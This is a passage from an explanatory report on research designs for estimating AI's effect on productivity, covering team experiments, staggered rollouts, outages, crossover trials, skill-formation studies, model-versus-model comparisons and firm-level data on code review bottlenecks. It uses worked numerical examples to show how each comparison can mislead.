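| Pair without AI | 115 | +0.245 | 0.01 to 0.48 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.373 | 0.17 to 0.58 | 7.7% |
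| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.392 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 15.0% |

AI raised the scores of people working alone by 0.373 standard deviations, or about 10% of the average score. It raised the scores of pairs by 0.392 − 0.245 = 0.147 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.10 to 0.39. The difference between these gains, called the interaction, is 0.147 − 0.373 = −0.226, which suggests that AI helped people working alone more than pairs. But the interval for the interaction runs from about −0.55 to 0.10, so AI may have helped both equally.

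Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that about 40% of the gain for people working alone (0.147 ÷ 0.373) came from help that is just as useful to a pair, and 60% from AI doing some of what a colleague would have done. They call this split indicative. The interval for pairs is so wide that the first share could be anywhere from none to all of the gain.

The gain for pairs may also be small because individuals and pairs both submitted mostly the assistant's text. In many of the proposals written with AI, more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the assistant. Such proposals would get similar scores whether one person or two submitted them, even if a colleague could have added a lot.

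For the best proposals, the interaction has the opposite sign. AI raised the share of proposals in the top 10% by 1.9 percentage points for people working alone and 5.5 points for pairs, an interaction of +3.6 points. This estimate is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero, with an interval from about −6 to 14 points. But this result matters more than the average to a company that develops only its best ideas, as Procter & Gamble hoped to.

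AI seems to have helped mainly by improving the ideas people started with. Everyone came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. The five were better on average with AI, but people were worse at choosing among them. People with AI picked their own best idea about 37% of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI.

Proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long, which may have helped the experts guess that AI had been used. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that longer proposals did not score better among people without AI, so length alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Procter & Gamble made gifts to Harvard Business School during the study and had earlier paid one of the researchers as a consultant, but the researchers report full intellectual independence.

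### Did one person with AI really match a pair?

The scores support the study's main claim that individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Individuals with AI scored 0.128 standard deviations higher than the pairs, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.35, so the pairs are unlikely to have been much better.

What AI replaced is less clear. Every pair joined an R&D specialist with a commercial one, so it had both a second person and a second kind of expertise. We can't tell how much of the pairs' 0.245 advantage came from each, because the experiment had no pairs from the same specialism. AI made up for missing expertise if two R&D specialists would have done no better than one, or for the lack of a second person of any specialism if two would have scored 0.245 higher than one.

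Some evidence suggests that AI helps by supplying expertise people lack. Without AI, R&D specialists working alone proposed more technical ideas than commercial specialists, and with AI this difference disappeared. If AI does help in this way, it might add much less to a team that already has all the expertise it needs. A manager of six engineers with the same expertise therefore can't infer from this experiment that three of them with AI would do as well as all six.

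A pair also uses twice as much labour as an individual. If two people work separately, the company gets two proposals to choose from. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two proposals scores on average 0.56 standard deviations higher than a single proposal, which is more than twice the advantage of a pair without AI. The real benefit would be smaller, because the higher-scoring proposal sometimes only had luckier ratings. Still, a fair test of whether people should work together would compare a pair with two individuals working separately.

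Comparisons between individuals and pairs are also less reliable than comparisons between people with and without AI, because the researchers moved people to individual work when their partner didn't turn up. About 60% of the people working alone were R&D specialists, compared with half of those in pairs. People working alone had also been at the company longer, about 12 years on average compared with 10. Adjusting for experience and several other characteristics, though not for specialism, raises the estimated advantage of pairs without AI from 0.245 to 0.307, but hardly changes the estimated gain from AI for people working alone.

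Most of the partners were strangers, and they had only one day together. Colleagues who have worked together for years know each other's strengths and can divide up a task without much discussion. Their F in the equation is probably larger, so the experiment may understate the value of a colleague. It also left out the weeks of reworking that follow a first proposal. However, the pairs didn't have to find time to meet, because both partners were free all day in the workshop. Procter & Gamble's executives had complained that people from the two departments struggled with this.

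*Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (De Stefano and Oseguera, 2026) describes a registered trial that repeats the four-way design with about 330 freelancers and is due to end in February 2027. The trial will record when and how often people consult a teammate or supervisor. But each group will have only about 55 individuals or pairs, so the trial's estimate of the interaction will probably be even less precise than the Procter & Gamble estimate.

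### Following people from team to team

A single team's output doesn't show how much each member contributed. *Team Players* (Weidmann and Deming, 2021) estimated this by repeatedly assigning people to new teams at random. Participants first took tests alone, which involved memorising material, finding the maximum of an unknown function and recognising patterns in shapes. They then solved similar problems in groups of three, with each person working in up to four groups over two visits.

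Weidmann and Deming used the members' individual scores to predict how well each group would do, then measured how far its score was above or below the prediction. One group's result can't show who was responsible, but if one person's groups keep beating their predictions while the teammates change at random, that person is probably the reason. Suppose Priya's four groups beat their predictions by 3, 1, 2 and 2 points. The average of 2 points estimates what she adds beyond her own skill at the problems, though with only four groups, much of that could be luck.

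Because of this noise, Weidmann and Deming focused on how much people differ instead of ranking them. In data on 255 people and 343 groups, a person who was one standard deviation better by this measure raised a group's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of individual skill at the task. These "team players" were better at recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes but did not have higher IQs. A planned check on a fourth kind of problem was inconclusive. Groups whose members were one standard deviation better on average scored 0.145 standard deviations higher, with a standard error of 0.109.

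In the team output equation, this skill is part of C, because people bring it with them from team to team. A researcher who tested people only on their own would miss it, and might then credit AI with the success of teams that happened to have more team players.

To study AI this way, researchers could flip a coin in each round to decide which groups get an assistant. Everyone would work both with and without AI, and with different colleagues each time. The average difference between groups with and without AI would be β. Researchers could also learn how AI changes a person's contribution to a team. Suppose Priya's groups beat the average group by 2 units when nobody has AI, but by only 0.5 when everybody does. AI adds 1.5 units less than usual to a team with Priya on it, perhaps because she explains things well and the assistant can too. Estimating this for one person would take many more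 than four rounds, but researchers could compare broader categories of people, such as senior and junior staff.

Skills that help a person get the most out of colleagues may also help them use AI. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which people led several randomly chosen human teams and also directed teams of AI agents. It concludes that a test with AI agents can measure how well people lead humans.

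### Using moves that happen anyway

Few companies would repeatedly reassign their experts to teams at random, but people change teams anyway. *Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) shows how to use these moves to estimate each person's contribution when only the output of whole teams is known.

Suppose three scientists work on different projects in pairs. Ava and Ben produce 24 units, Ava and Carl produce 20, and Ben and Carl produce 18. If a pair's output is the sum of two contributions, Ava must contribute 13, Ben 11 and Carl 7. If we had seen only Ava and Ben's project, we couldn't have divided the 24 units between them.

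This calculation assumes that F is zero. If 3 of Ava and Ben's 24 units come from how well they work together, the true contributions are 11.5 for Ava, 9.5 for Ben and 8.5 for Carl. The simple method therefore overstates Ava's and Ben's contributions by 1.5 units each and understates Carl's by 1.5. To address this, Bonhomme also developed a model that sorts people into types and allows some combinations of types to work better than others. *Heterogeneous Complementarity and Team Design* builds on that model to study teams of real estate agents.

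The method also requires that people don't choose partners according to how well a particular project is about to go. It isn't a problem if strong people prefer to work with each other, because the method accounts for lasting differences between people. But if Ava joins Ben just after he has found something promising, some of his luck will look like her contribution.

Bonhomme also separates how much of the variation between teams comes from individual differences and how much comes from sorting, the tendency of strong people to work together. If individual contributions have a variance of 9 and people pair up at random, the pairs' totals have a variance of 18. If the correlation between partners' contributions is 0.5, the variance is 27, and a third of it comes from sorting. More sorting widens the gap between the strongest and weakest teams and makes it more misleading to compare teams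 that chose AI with teams that didn't.

A company could use its records from before AI to predict each team's output, then assign AI to teams by lottery. If a team with AI produces 27 units against a prediction of 24, and a team without it produces 21 against a prediction of 20, the estimated effect of AI is 3 − 1 = 2 units. With enough teams, this works even if the predictions are poor, because the lottery spreads their errors evenly across both groups. Good predictions make the estimate more precise and let the company check whether AI adds more to strong teams or weak ones.

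The company should compare the teams using their membership from before it announced the lottery results, because the most enthusiastic people may move to the winning teams afterward.

### Replacing a colleague with AI

In other experiments, AI replaces a team member. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent. The participants were recruited online to be representative of the US population, so few were probably experts. Each team used a shared workspace to make ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only humans could submit an ad.

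Teams of a person and an AI agent produced 50% more ads per worker than human pairs. If only people count as workers, replacing one person in a pair with AI reduced the team's output by a quarter but halved the number of people it needed. For example, if two people make 20 ads together, that is 10 per worker, and 50% more is 15 ads for a person with an agent.

The 50% figure also doesn't measure the uplift from AI, because it compares a person working with an agent to a pair of people. The pair's output depends on both people's contributions and how well they fit together, while the output of a person with an agent depends on one person's contribution and AI's effect. The difference is AI's effect minus everything the second person would have added. To find AI's effect, researchers would also need people working alone, as in the Procter & Gamble experiment.

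The remaining person also contributes differently. People with an agent sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. They managed the work more and did less of it, so someone who is valuable in one kind of team may not be equally valuable in the other.

Human–AI teams wrote better text than all-human teams but chose worse images, and their ads were more alike. When Ju and Aral ran the ads on X, where they appeared about 5 million times, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

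A related experiment, *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025), gives the best evidence here that AI suits some people better than others, which is the G in the equation. It paired 1,258 people with agents whose personalities were randomly assigned by a line in their instructions, such as one telling the agent to act more or less conscientious or agreeable. Some pairings clearly went badly. Extraverted people's ads were 0.39 standard deviations worse with a conscientious agent, and conscientious people's ads were 0.29 worse with an agreeable one. The agents in these pairings pushed back slightly less, which may be part of the reason.

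A 0.39 difference is as large as the whole gain from AI in the Procter & Gamble experiment, although the two studies measured quality differently. In a trial that gives everyone the same assistant, the effect may therefore vary greatly from person to person, which the average would not show. But the three largest effects of pairing in Ju and Aral's experiment were all harmful, so it is better evidence that bad matches do harm than that good ones help. They also didn't test whether the ads improved when people were given the assistant personality that the results suggested would suit them.

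### What happens when someone redesigns the groups

Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, ran that kind of test at the US Air Force Academy. First-year students there live, eat and study in squadrons that each include about 30 first-years. The Academy had assigned them to squadrons at random for years, and in its records, students with low predicted grades did better when more of their squadron had high verbal scores on the SAT, a college admissions test.

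Carrell and colleagues used this result to design better squadrons for students who entered in 2007 and 2008. They put students with low predicted grades together with many high scorers, which left other squadrons made up mostly of students in the middle. They randomly assigned half of the students to the designed squadrons and the rest to ordinary ones.

| Predicted grades | Expected effect on grade average | Actual effect |
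|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Highest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The students whom the design was meant to help did worse. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when Carrell and colleagues simulated the experiment assuming their predictions were right, only one of 1,000 runs showed a significantly negative effect. The original estimates also seem sound, because they held up in the ordinary squadrons during the same years.

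The designed squadrons probably changed whom the students spent time with. The share of weak students' study partners who were also weak was 17 percentage points higher in these squadrons. Choosing partners at random would have produced about 12.5 points of that increase, since the squadrons contained more weak students. The rest suggests that weak students sought each other out. Only about a quarter of students answered the survey behind these figures, but records of whom they chose as roommates show a similar pattern. Carrell and colleagues couldn't rule out that losing the middling students, who might have helped the weak ones directly, also hurt them.

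The older data showed no sign of this. A few of the squadrons formed at random also had many strong and weak students and few in between, and their weak students did, if anything, slightly better than usual.

A company that rebuilds its teams around AI could make the same mistake. If a trial finds that novices gain most from AI when a teammate already uses it well, the company might form teams of only expert users and novices. The expert users may then work mainly with each other, and the novices may take their questions to the assistant. F and G depend on who actually works with whom, so estimates from the old teams may not apply to the new ones.

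The same goes for a company that reads about the Procter & Gamble experiment and replaces its pairs with individuals who have AI. The people who worked alone in that experiment had been at the company for about 12 years, in a business where R&D and commercial staff routinely develop products together. They may have been able to judge the assistant's commercial or technical suggestions because they had learned from colleagues in the other department. New staff who had always worked alone with AI would not have that experience.

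A company can find out by doing what the Academy did and reorganising a random half of its teams first. It would also need to measure the effect separately for the people the change is meant to help. The designed squadrons changed average grades across all students by only 0.001 points, so the Academy would have missed the harm if it had looked only at that average.

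## How can AI's effect be separated from learning and change over time?

Even a company that keeps the same people on the same teams can misjudge AI if it simply compares their output before and after the AI arrives. Suppose a team finishes 20 projects in the quarter before it gets an assistant, and 30 in the same quarter a year later. The extra ten might break down like this:

| What changed during the year | Extra projects |
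|---|---|
| The assistant helped from the first day | 2 |
| The engineers learned to use it better | 2 |
| The developer released a better version | 1 |
| The team reorganised its work | 2 |
| The engineers got better at the job itself | 3 |

The last 3 projects don't count as an effect of AI, because the engineers would have improved anyway. Whether some of the others count depends on the estimand. A researcher studying the effect of the original version should leave out the project that came from the update, but a manager who pays for a subscription should count it, because the subscription includes updates. The 2 projects from reorganising count if the team reorganised because of AI, but not if a new manager would have reorganised it anyway.

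A control group observed over the same months shows how much people would have improved without AI. To separate the other changes, it helps if teams start using AI at different, randomly chosen times. On any given day all the teams have the same version of the tool, so comparing teams that have had it for six months with teams that have had it for one shows what experience with it adds. Comparing the first month of teams that started in January with the first month of teams that started in July shows what the updates added. (The July teams have had six more months at the job, so researchers should measure each set of teams against teams without AI at the time.)

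People may use a tool less as time passes. In Dillon and colleagues' trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, 55% of workers with access used it in the peak week, just after they got it, but only about 37% used it in a typical week of the last two months. A trial that stopped after a month would have measured the tool's use only while it was still new.

### Staggered rollouts

Companies often introduce AI to one team after another. Researchers can then use the teams that are still waiting as a comparison group, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. If a team's output rises from 10 to 14 units after it gets AI, while a waiting team's rises from 12 to 13, the estimated effect is 4 − 1 = 3 units. The teams don't have to start at the same level, but the method assumes that without AI their output would have changed by the same amount.

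The method can give a badly wrong estimate when the early teams serve as the comparison for the late ones. Suppose two teams would each produce 10 units in every period without AI. The early team gets AI in period two, gains 1 unit, and gains 3 in period three as its members learn to use it. The late team gets AI in period three and gains 1.

| Team | Period one | Period two | Period three |
|---|---|---|---|
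| Early | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Late | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Between periods two and three, the late team's output rises by 1 unit and the early team's by 2. The early team already had AI in both periods, and its rise of 2 units was an effect of AI. A researcher who uses the early team as the comparison subtracts that effect, gets 1 − 2 = −1, and concludes that AI made the late team less productive, even though AI lowered neither team's output.

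A common regression makes this comparison automatically, though few researchers would make it on purpose. The regression adjusts for lasting differences between teams and for changes that affect every team in a period, then estimates a single effect of AI. In this example, it averages the −1 with the valid estimate of +1 from period two, when the late team did not yet have AI. The result is zero, although AI added an average of 1.67 units in the periods when a team had it.

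If the effect of AI is the same in every period, the early team's gain doesn't change, so the comparison subtracts nothing by mistake. If the effect fades, the comparison overstates AI's effect on the late team. For example, if the early team's gain had fallen from 3 units to 1, the estimate for the late team would have been 1 − (−2) = 3 units instead of 1.

Researchers can fix this by comparing teams that have AI only with teams that have not yet received it. In period two, this gives the correct effect of 1 unit. In period three, both teams have AI, so researchers can't estimate the effect from their data. If there were a third team that had no AI and still produced 10 units, they would correctly find gains of 3 for the early team and 1 for the late one. To measure AI's effect after a year, a company therefore has to keep some teams without it for a year.

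The 66 firms in the Copilot trial also started at different times, but each had its own control group, chosen by lottery. Dillon and colleagues compared workers only with others at the same firm over the same months, so workers who already had Copilot never served as the comparison for those who got it later.

### Customer-support agents in 2020 and 2021

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied one of the first large rollouts of generative AI. A business-software company gave some of its customer-support agents an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. During text chats with small-business owners, it suggested replies agents could use, edit or ignore. The rollout took place mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, so the results are for a tool far weaker than today's.

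Agents got access to the assistant at different times because the company had a limited budget and only two people trained the agents, in small groups. On average, the share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. The data cover 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom used the assistant at some point.

The measured gain depends heavily on the comparison. The table shows how many more customer problems agents with AI solved per hour.

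| Comparison | Apparent gain from AI |
|---|---|
| Agents with AI and agents who never got it | 0.8 |
| The same agents before and after they got AI | 0.5 |
| Adjusted for month and location | 0.47 |
| Also adjusted for each agent's usual output and time in the job | 0.30 |

The first figure is too high partly because managers had picked better agents to use AI. Those agents solved 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. The before-and-after figure includes the improvement that comes with experience. The final estimate of 0.30 is a gain of about 15%.

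Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with several methods that avoid the bias staggered rollouts can cause, and the results barely changed. That makes sense, because almost all of the gain appeared in the first month, and it grew slightly in the second and then stayed level. Agents who started later used a more recently updated assistant but gained about as much in their first month as earlier agents had, so the updates probably explain little of the effect.

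Managers might still have chosen agents who were about to improve. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date when AI first reached an agent's company, office and team, which depends less on the individual agent. The estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.55, so choosing promising agents probably didn't inflate the original figure. But the estimate is not very precise, since it nearly doubled under a reasonable alternative method. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents might have resolved this, but the researchers had no data identifying its control group. They instead compared the pilot agents who got AI with all the agents who didn't have it, which loses the benefit of randomising. The result was similar to the main one.

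Agents with less than a month in the job gained most, solving about 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year showed no gain in problems solved and a small fall in quality. Regression to the mean casts doubt on the similar pattern at Alibaba, but it is less of a worry here because luck doesn't affect how long someone has worked at a company.

Support agents generally started out resolving about 1.8 problems an hour. Those who never got AI took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start took two months. These averages also depend on which agents stayed. By industry estimates, about 60% of support agents leave their jobs each year, and if the weakest leave first, the average rises even if no one improves. AI made new agents less likely to leave. If it kept weaker agents who would otherwise have quit, the averages understate how much faster people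 improved with AI.

The agents worked alone, and the quality of one agent's work didn't directly affect another's. So the study is good evidence on individual learning, but it provides little evidence on teams whose members depend on each other.

### What outages can reveal

An agent who solves more problems with AI may have learned from its suggestions, or may just be following them. To find out which, researchers need to see how the same agent works without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages of the AI system, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. One began when a software engineer ran a test that crashed the system. Outages are useful because the agents didn't choose them and couldn't prepare for them.

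When the assistant was working, agents finished chats about 10% to 15% faster than before they had it. During outages, they were still 15% to 25% faster. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months were. This improvement during outages occurred among agents who had followed many of the assistant's suggestions in their first month, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

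This last result is the best evidence that the agents learned something from AI. If they had improved only through practice, those who ignored the suggestions should have got faster too. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them may have been keener to learn in general.

The size of the gain is doubtful. In the data, agents worked faster when the assistant was down than when it was running. Outages were rare, so this more likely reflects chance or an unusual mix of customers than a real difference. Some agents kept receiving suggestions during an outage, depending on when they had logged in or which server they used. Others may have had help for part of a chat, since a typical chat took 40 minutes. Either would make agents look as if they had learned more than they had. The outage data measure only how long chats took. The researchers couldn't tell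 whether an individual chat had solved the customer's problem, so an agent who gave up on hard problems sooner would look faster.

Governments have also caused outages, as when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in April 2023. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study the short-term effect of losing access. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), they found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' output, although less experienced users improved.

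A study of a ban measures how much output people lose when AI is taken away, which equals what they originally gained only if using AI had no lasting effect on them. Suppose a developer produces 10 units before getting AI, 14 with it and 13 after losing it, because 3 units' worth of what AI taught them remains. Gaining AI added 4 units but losing it removes only 1, so a small loss after a ban doesn't show that ChatGPT had been useless. If the developer had instead fallen out of practice and produced only 8 units after the ban, the loss would be 6 units, more than the original gain.

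### Crossover trials and carryover

In a crossover trial, everyone works both with and without AI, in a random order. The trial compares each person with themselves, so differences in skill between people add much less noise and fewer participants are needed. This is useful for studying experts, who are scarce and expensive.

Randomizing the order of the conditions also accounts for the effect of ordinary practice. Suppose people produce 10 units without AI, AI adds 4, and practice adds 1 in the second period whichever condition comes first. Let c be the carryover, any effect of earlier AI use that persists after AI is taken away.

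| Order | First period | Second period | Output with AI minus output without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 14 | 11 + c | 3 − c |
| AI second | 10 | 15 | 5 |

If carryover (c) is zero, the average difference is (3 + 5) ÷ 2 = 4, which is correct. Practice makes AI look worse when it comes first and better when it comes second, and these errors cancel. Carryover affects only the people who had AI first, so it doesn't cancel, and the estimate becomes 4 − c/2.

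If people learn something from AI that is worth 2 units afterwards, the estimated effect is only 3, whereas it is 5 if they become dependent on AI and lose 2 units. A tool that erodes its users' skills therefore looks better in a crossover trial than one that improves them, even if both help equally while people are using them.

In drug trials, doctors can often wait for the first drug to leave the body before they start the second. Waiting doesn't work as well for AI, because people may remember for years what they learned. Teams can also carry an effect over in other ways. Documentation that an AI assistant wrote in the first period is still there in the second, and so is a new way of dividing up the work.

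Researchers can avoid the bias by using only the first period, when nobody has had AI before. In this example, the estimate is then 14 − 10 = 4 whatever c is, but it loses the precision that motivated the crossover. Alternatively, they can add a group that never gets AI. This group produces 11 units in the second period, and comparing that with the output of people who have just lost AI gives c.

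Carryover could also affect METR's developer trials, because each developer did some tasks with AI and some without. If a developer lets AI write part of a project and then knows that part less well, a later task without AI may take longer, which would make AI seem to save more time than it does.

### How AI changes what people learn

Carryover can bias a trial, but it can also be the trial's most important finding. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measured it with logic puzzles. People first solved puzzles alone. In a second phase, the experiment randomly offered them cheap AI help, expensive AI help or none. They then solved puzzles alone again.

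The puzzle-solvers' score, a rate of reward, rose between the first and last phases by 1.32 with cheap help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.95 with none. The cheap-help group improved by 0.63 less than the group with no AI, though the evidence for this difference is weak, since it reached only the 10% level in a one-sided test for harm. A before-and-after comparison of the cheap-help group alone would be misleading, because it would suggest that practising with AI had made people better, when people also improved without it.

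In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found stronger evidence of harm among software developers. The two Anthropic researchers asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete programming tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a test without AI.

The developers who had used AI scored 17% lower. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the difference as 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few developers the data are compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 1.3. On average, the developers with AI learned less and did not finish significantly faster. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that the gap was widest on debugging questions. That is worrying for teams, because someone has to find the mistakes in AI-written code. If junior engineers don't learn how, more of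 that work will fall to their senior colleagues, and a trial that measures only the juniors' output while they have AI won't detect that extra work.

Shen and Tamkin identified six ways in which developers used the assistant. Those who handed over all the coding worked somewhat faster but learned little about the library. In three of the six patterns, developers stayed mentally engaged and learned well. These findings don't show that companies should train people to use those three patterns, because developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who stayed engaged might have learned most anyway. A trial could test whether the pattern matters by randomly assigning some people to ask for explanations and others to ask for finished code.

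In another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026), participants looked for the root cause of a problem, some with an AI assistant, and then answered questions without one. Earlier access to AI modestly improved the answers of less educated participants and did not harm those of more educated participants. However, the questions were about the task they had just done, so participants may have remembered the assistant's analysis without getting better at analysing new problems. Shen and Tamkin's test also covered material from the session, but it asked developers to understand and debug code, which is hard to do just by remembering an answer.

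Both experiments tested people soon after they had used AI, and neither shows what happens to an expert who uses it for years. Experts already have the skills that Shen and Tamkin's developers were trying to learn, but they could still lose some through lack of practice or fail to develop new ones as their field changes.

### Comparing one model with another

After many developers refused to work without AI in its second trial, METR considered shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. In November 2026 it published a pilot of a different design, in which all participants have AI but the models differ.

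METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task of making a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing AI model) run faster. Each person had eight hours of active work, not counting time when only the AI was busy. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4).

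This design should lead to fewer refusals than in METR's second trial because nobody has to give up AI, fewer withheld tasks because METR chooses the task, and less uncertainty about hours because only active human time counts. Each person also works with only one of the models, so skills learned with one can't carry over to work with the other.

A fixed task has limits. The speed of a script is easy to measure, so people and their AI agents can try many changes and keep whatever works, which they can't do in most research. A speed-up can also be large when the difference in results is small. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's running time to 20 minutes after eight hours of work. People with the newer model reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, then run out of good ideas and finish at 19. The newer model is 1.8 times as fast by METR's measure, but a company that gives everyone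 eight hours gets a script that takes only 5% less time to run.

The pilot also can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, because nobody worked without it. To get that figure, we would have to multiply two speed-ups:

newer model over no AI = older model over no AI × newer model over older model

The pilot compares only the two models, and estimates that people work 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast as they are without AI, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 halves their speed, they work at 0.9 times their speed without AI when they use Fable 5, and would do better without either model. The second case is unlikely for a model this capable, but the pilot's data fit both cases equally well.

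METR's early-2025 trial can't supply the missing number, because it tested older models on ordinary tasks in projects the developers knew well. To get it, someone would have to do the fixed task without AI. A few people might be enough, but if they couldn't match the older model's eight-hour result however long they worked, we couldn't calculate a speed-up.

Many decisions don't require a comparison with no AI. A company that already has Opus 4.6 and is considering paying more for Fable 5 needs to know the difference between the two. But forecasters who want to know how much AI has sped up research overall do need the comparison with no AI, and it gets harder to make each year as people forget how they used to work.

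A US export-control order provided a similar comparison in everyday work. From 12 June to 1 July 2026, no customer could use Fable 5, which left Opus 4.8 as the best model available to its users. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed developers before Fable 5's release, while they had it, during the suspension and after it returned. Developers who never used Fable 5 served as the control group. This is a good way to separate a model's effect from learning, because learning alone wouldn't make developers worse on 12 June and better again on 1 July.

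When Fable 5 users lost the model, the share of their pull requests that projects accepted barely changed. This doesn't contradict METR's pilot, because Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 and the gap between the models was probably smaller than in the pilot. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how many pull requests developers submit. A developer who submits ten a week with Fable 5 and five without it, and gets 80% accepted either way, has lost half their output. Developers who expected Fable 5 to return might also have saved their hardest work for July, which would have kept the acceptance rate up during the suspension even if the weaker model was worse at that work.

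## Do individual gains from AI raise the output of the whole organisation?

A developer who submits twice as many pull requests gives the company twice as much software only if colleagues can review, test and release the extra code, and they may have no more time than before.

Suppose each engineer at a company works 40 hours a week. Each code change takes 3 hours to write and 1 hour for a colleague to review, so the company completes 10 changes a week per engineer. An AI assistant cuts the writing time to 2 hours. The effect on output depends on how long the AI-assisted code takes to review.

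| Review time per change | Total time per change | Changes per engineer per week | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 hours | 13.3 | 33% |
| 1.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 11.4 | 14% |
| 2 hours | 4 hours | 10 | 0% |

In every row, engineers write code 50% faster. Output rises by only 33% even if reviewing takes no longer than before, because a quarter of the original work hasn't sped up. If each review takes an extra hour, output doesn't rise at all. A trial that timed only the code writing would measure the same benefit in all three cases.

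The example also assumes that engineers can use the time they save to review code. If only two senior engineers may approve code and neither has spare time, the extra code waits in a queue.

### Coding agents at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this question with records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They include each stage of work from the first lines of code to the finished feature, so Chen and Stratton could estimate the effects of coding assistants and coding agents separately at each stage.

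| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished work | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

All three effects of agents on code are statistically significant, but only the effect on commits is significant for assistants. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and projects that firms marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work. For agents, they could rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, which is about half the 23% increase in pull requests.

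The averages for code and for finished work both include employees who never used the tools, so their inclusion doesn't explain the gap between the two. Because the figures cover whole firms, they also reflect any extra work for reviewers.

Firms might have finished the same number of tasks because the tasks had become bigger. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed.

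They attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revisions. Reviewers therefore had more code to check and more to correct. Revisions also send work back to the author, which uses up some of the time AI saved.

A firm could also benefit by producing the same amount with fewer people. If output stays the same while the number of engineers falls by 10%, output per engineer rises by 11%. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total workforce. For engineers alone, they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so they may have missed a moderate gain in output per engineer.

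MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern in research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. Developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. More apps reached popular app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. The 30% is well above Chen and Stratton's limit of 12%, perhaps because some developers can release software without waiting for a colleague's approval. In both studies, though, the gain shrinks between code and finished product, and the download figures suggest that even finished products can add little value.

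### Why some firms adopt earlier

Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all, so they had to assume that both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without AI. They argue that when a firm adopts AI depends heavily on procurement. Before buying a tool, firms gather information, get security and legal approval and run small pilots. How long this takes varies a lot between firms and plausibly has little to do with how fast they are growing.

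The argument explains how long firms wait for AI tools better than it explains when they start looking for them. A firm may start looking because it is expanding or because it needs to cut costs. The length of the wait may not be random either, since a small, fast-growing company may need fewer approvals than a large, slow-growing one.

The 12% upper limit on AI's effect on finished work should be about 7% if early adopters' output would have grown 5 percentage points faster even without AI, and about 17% if it would have grown 5 points slower. But either difference in growth would probably shift the estimates for code in the same direction as those for finished work, so the gap between the two is more reliable than either figure. Something other than AI could explain the gap only if it increased early adopters' code but not their finished work, such as starting large products that they hadn't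 completed by March 2026.

The employment figures give some indirect support to Chen and Stratton's assumption. If growing firms had adopted agents first, their workforces should have grown relative to those of other firms, but the estimated effect on total employment was close to zero, with little uncertainty. Fast-growing firms could still have adopted first if AI cut about as many jobs as their growth added, but that would be an unlikely coincidence. A stronger test would compare firms that began the approval process in the same month but completed it at different speeds.

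Even if the estimates are right, they may not last. Agents were still new when the data ended, and firms may find quicker ways to review code.

### A research sprint with AI

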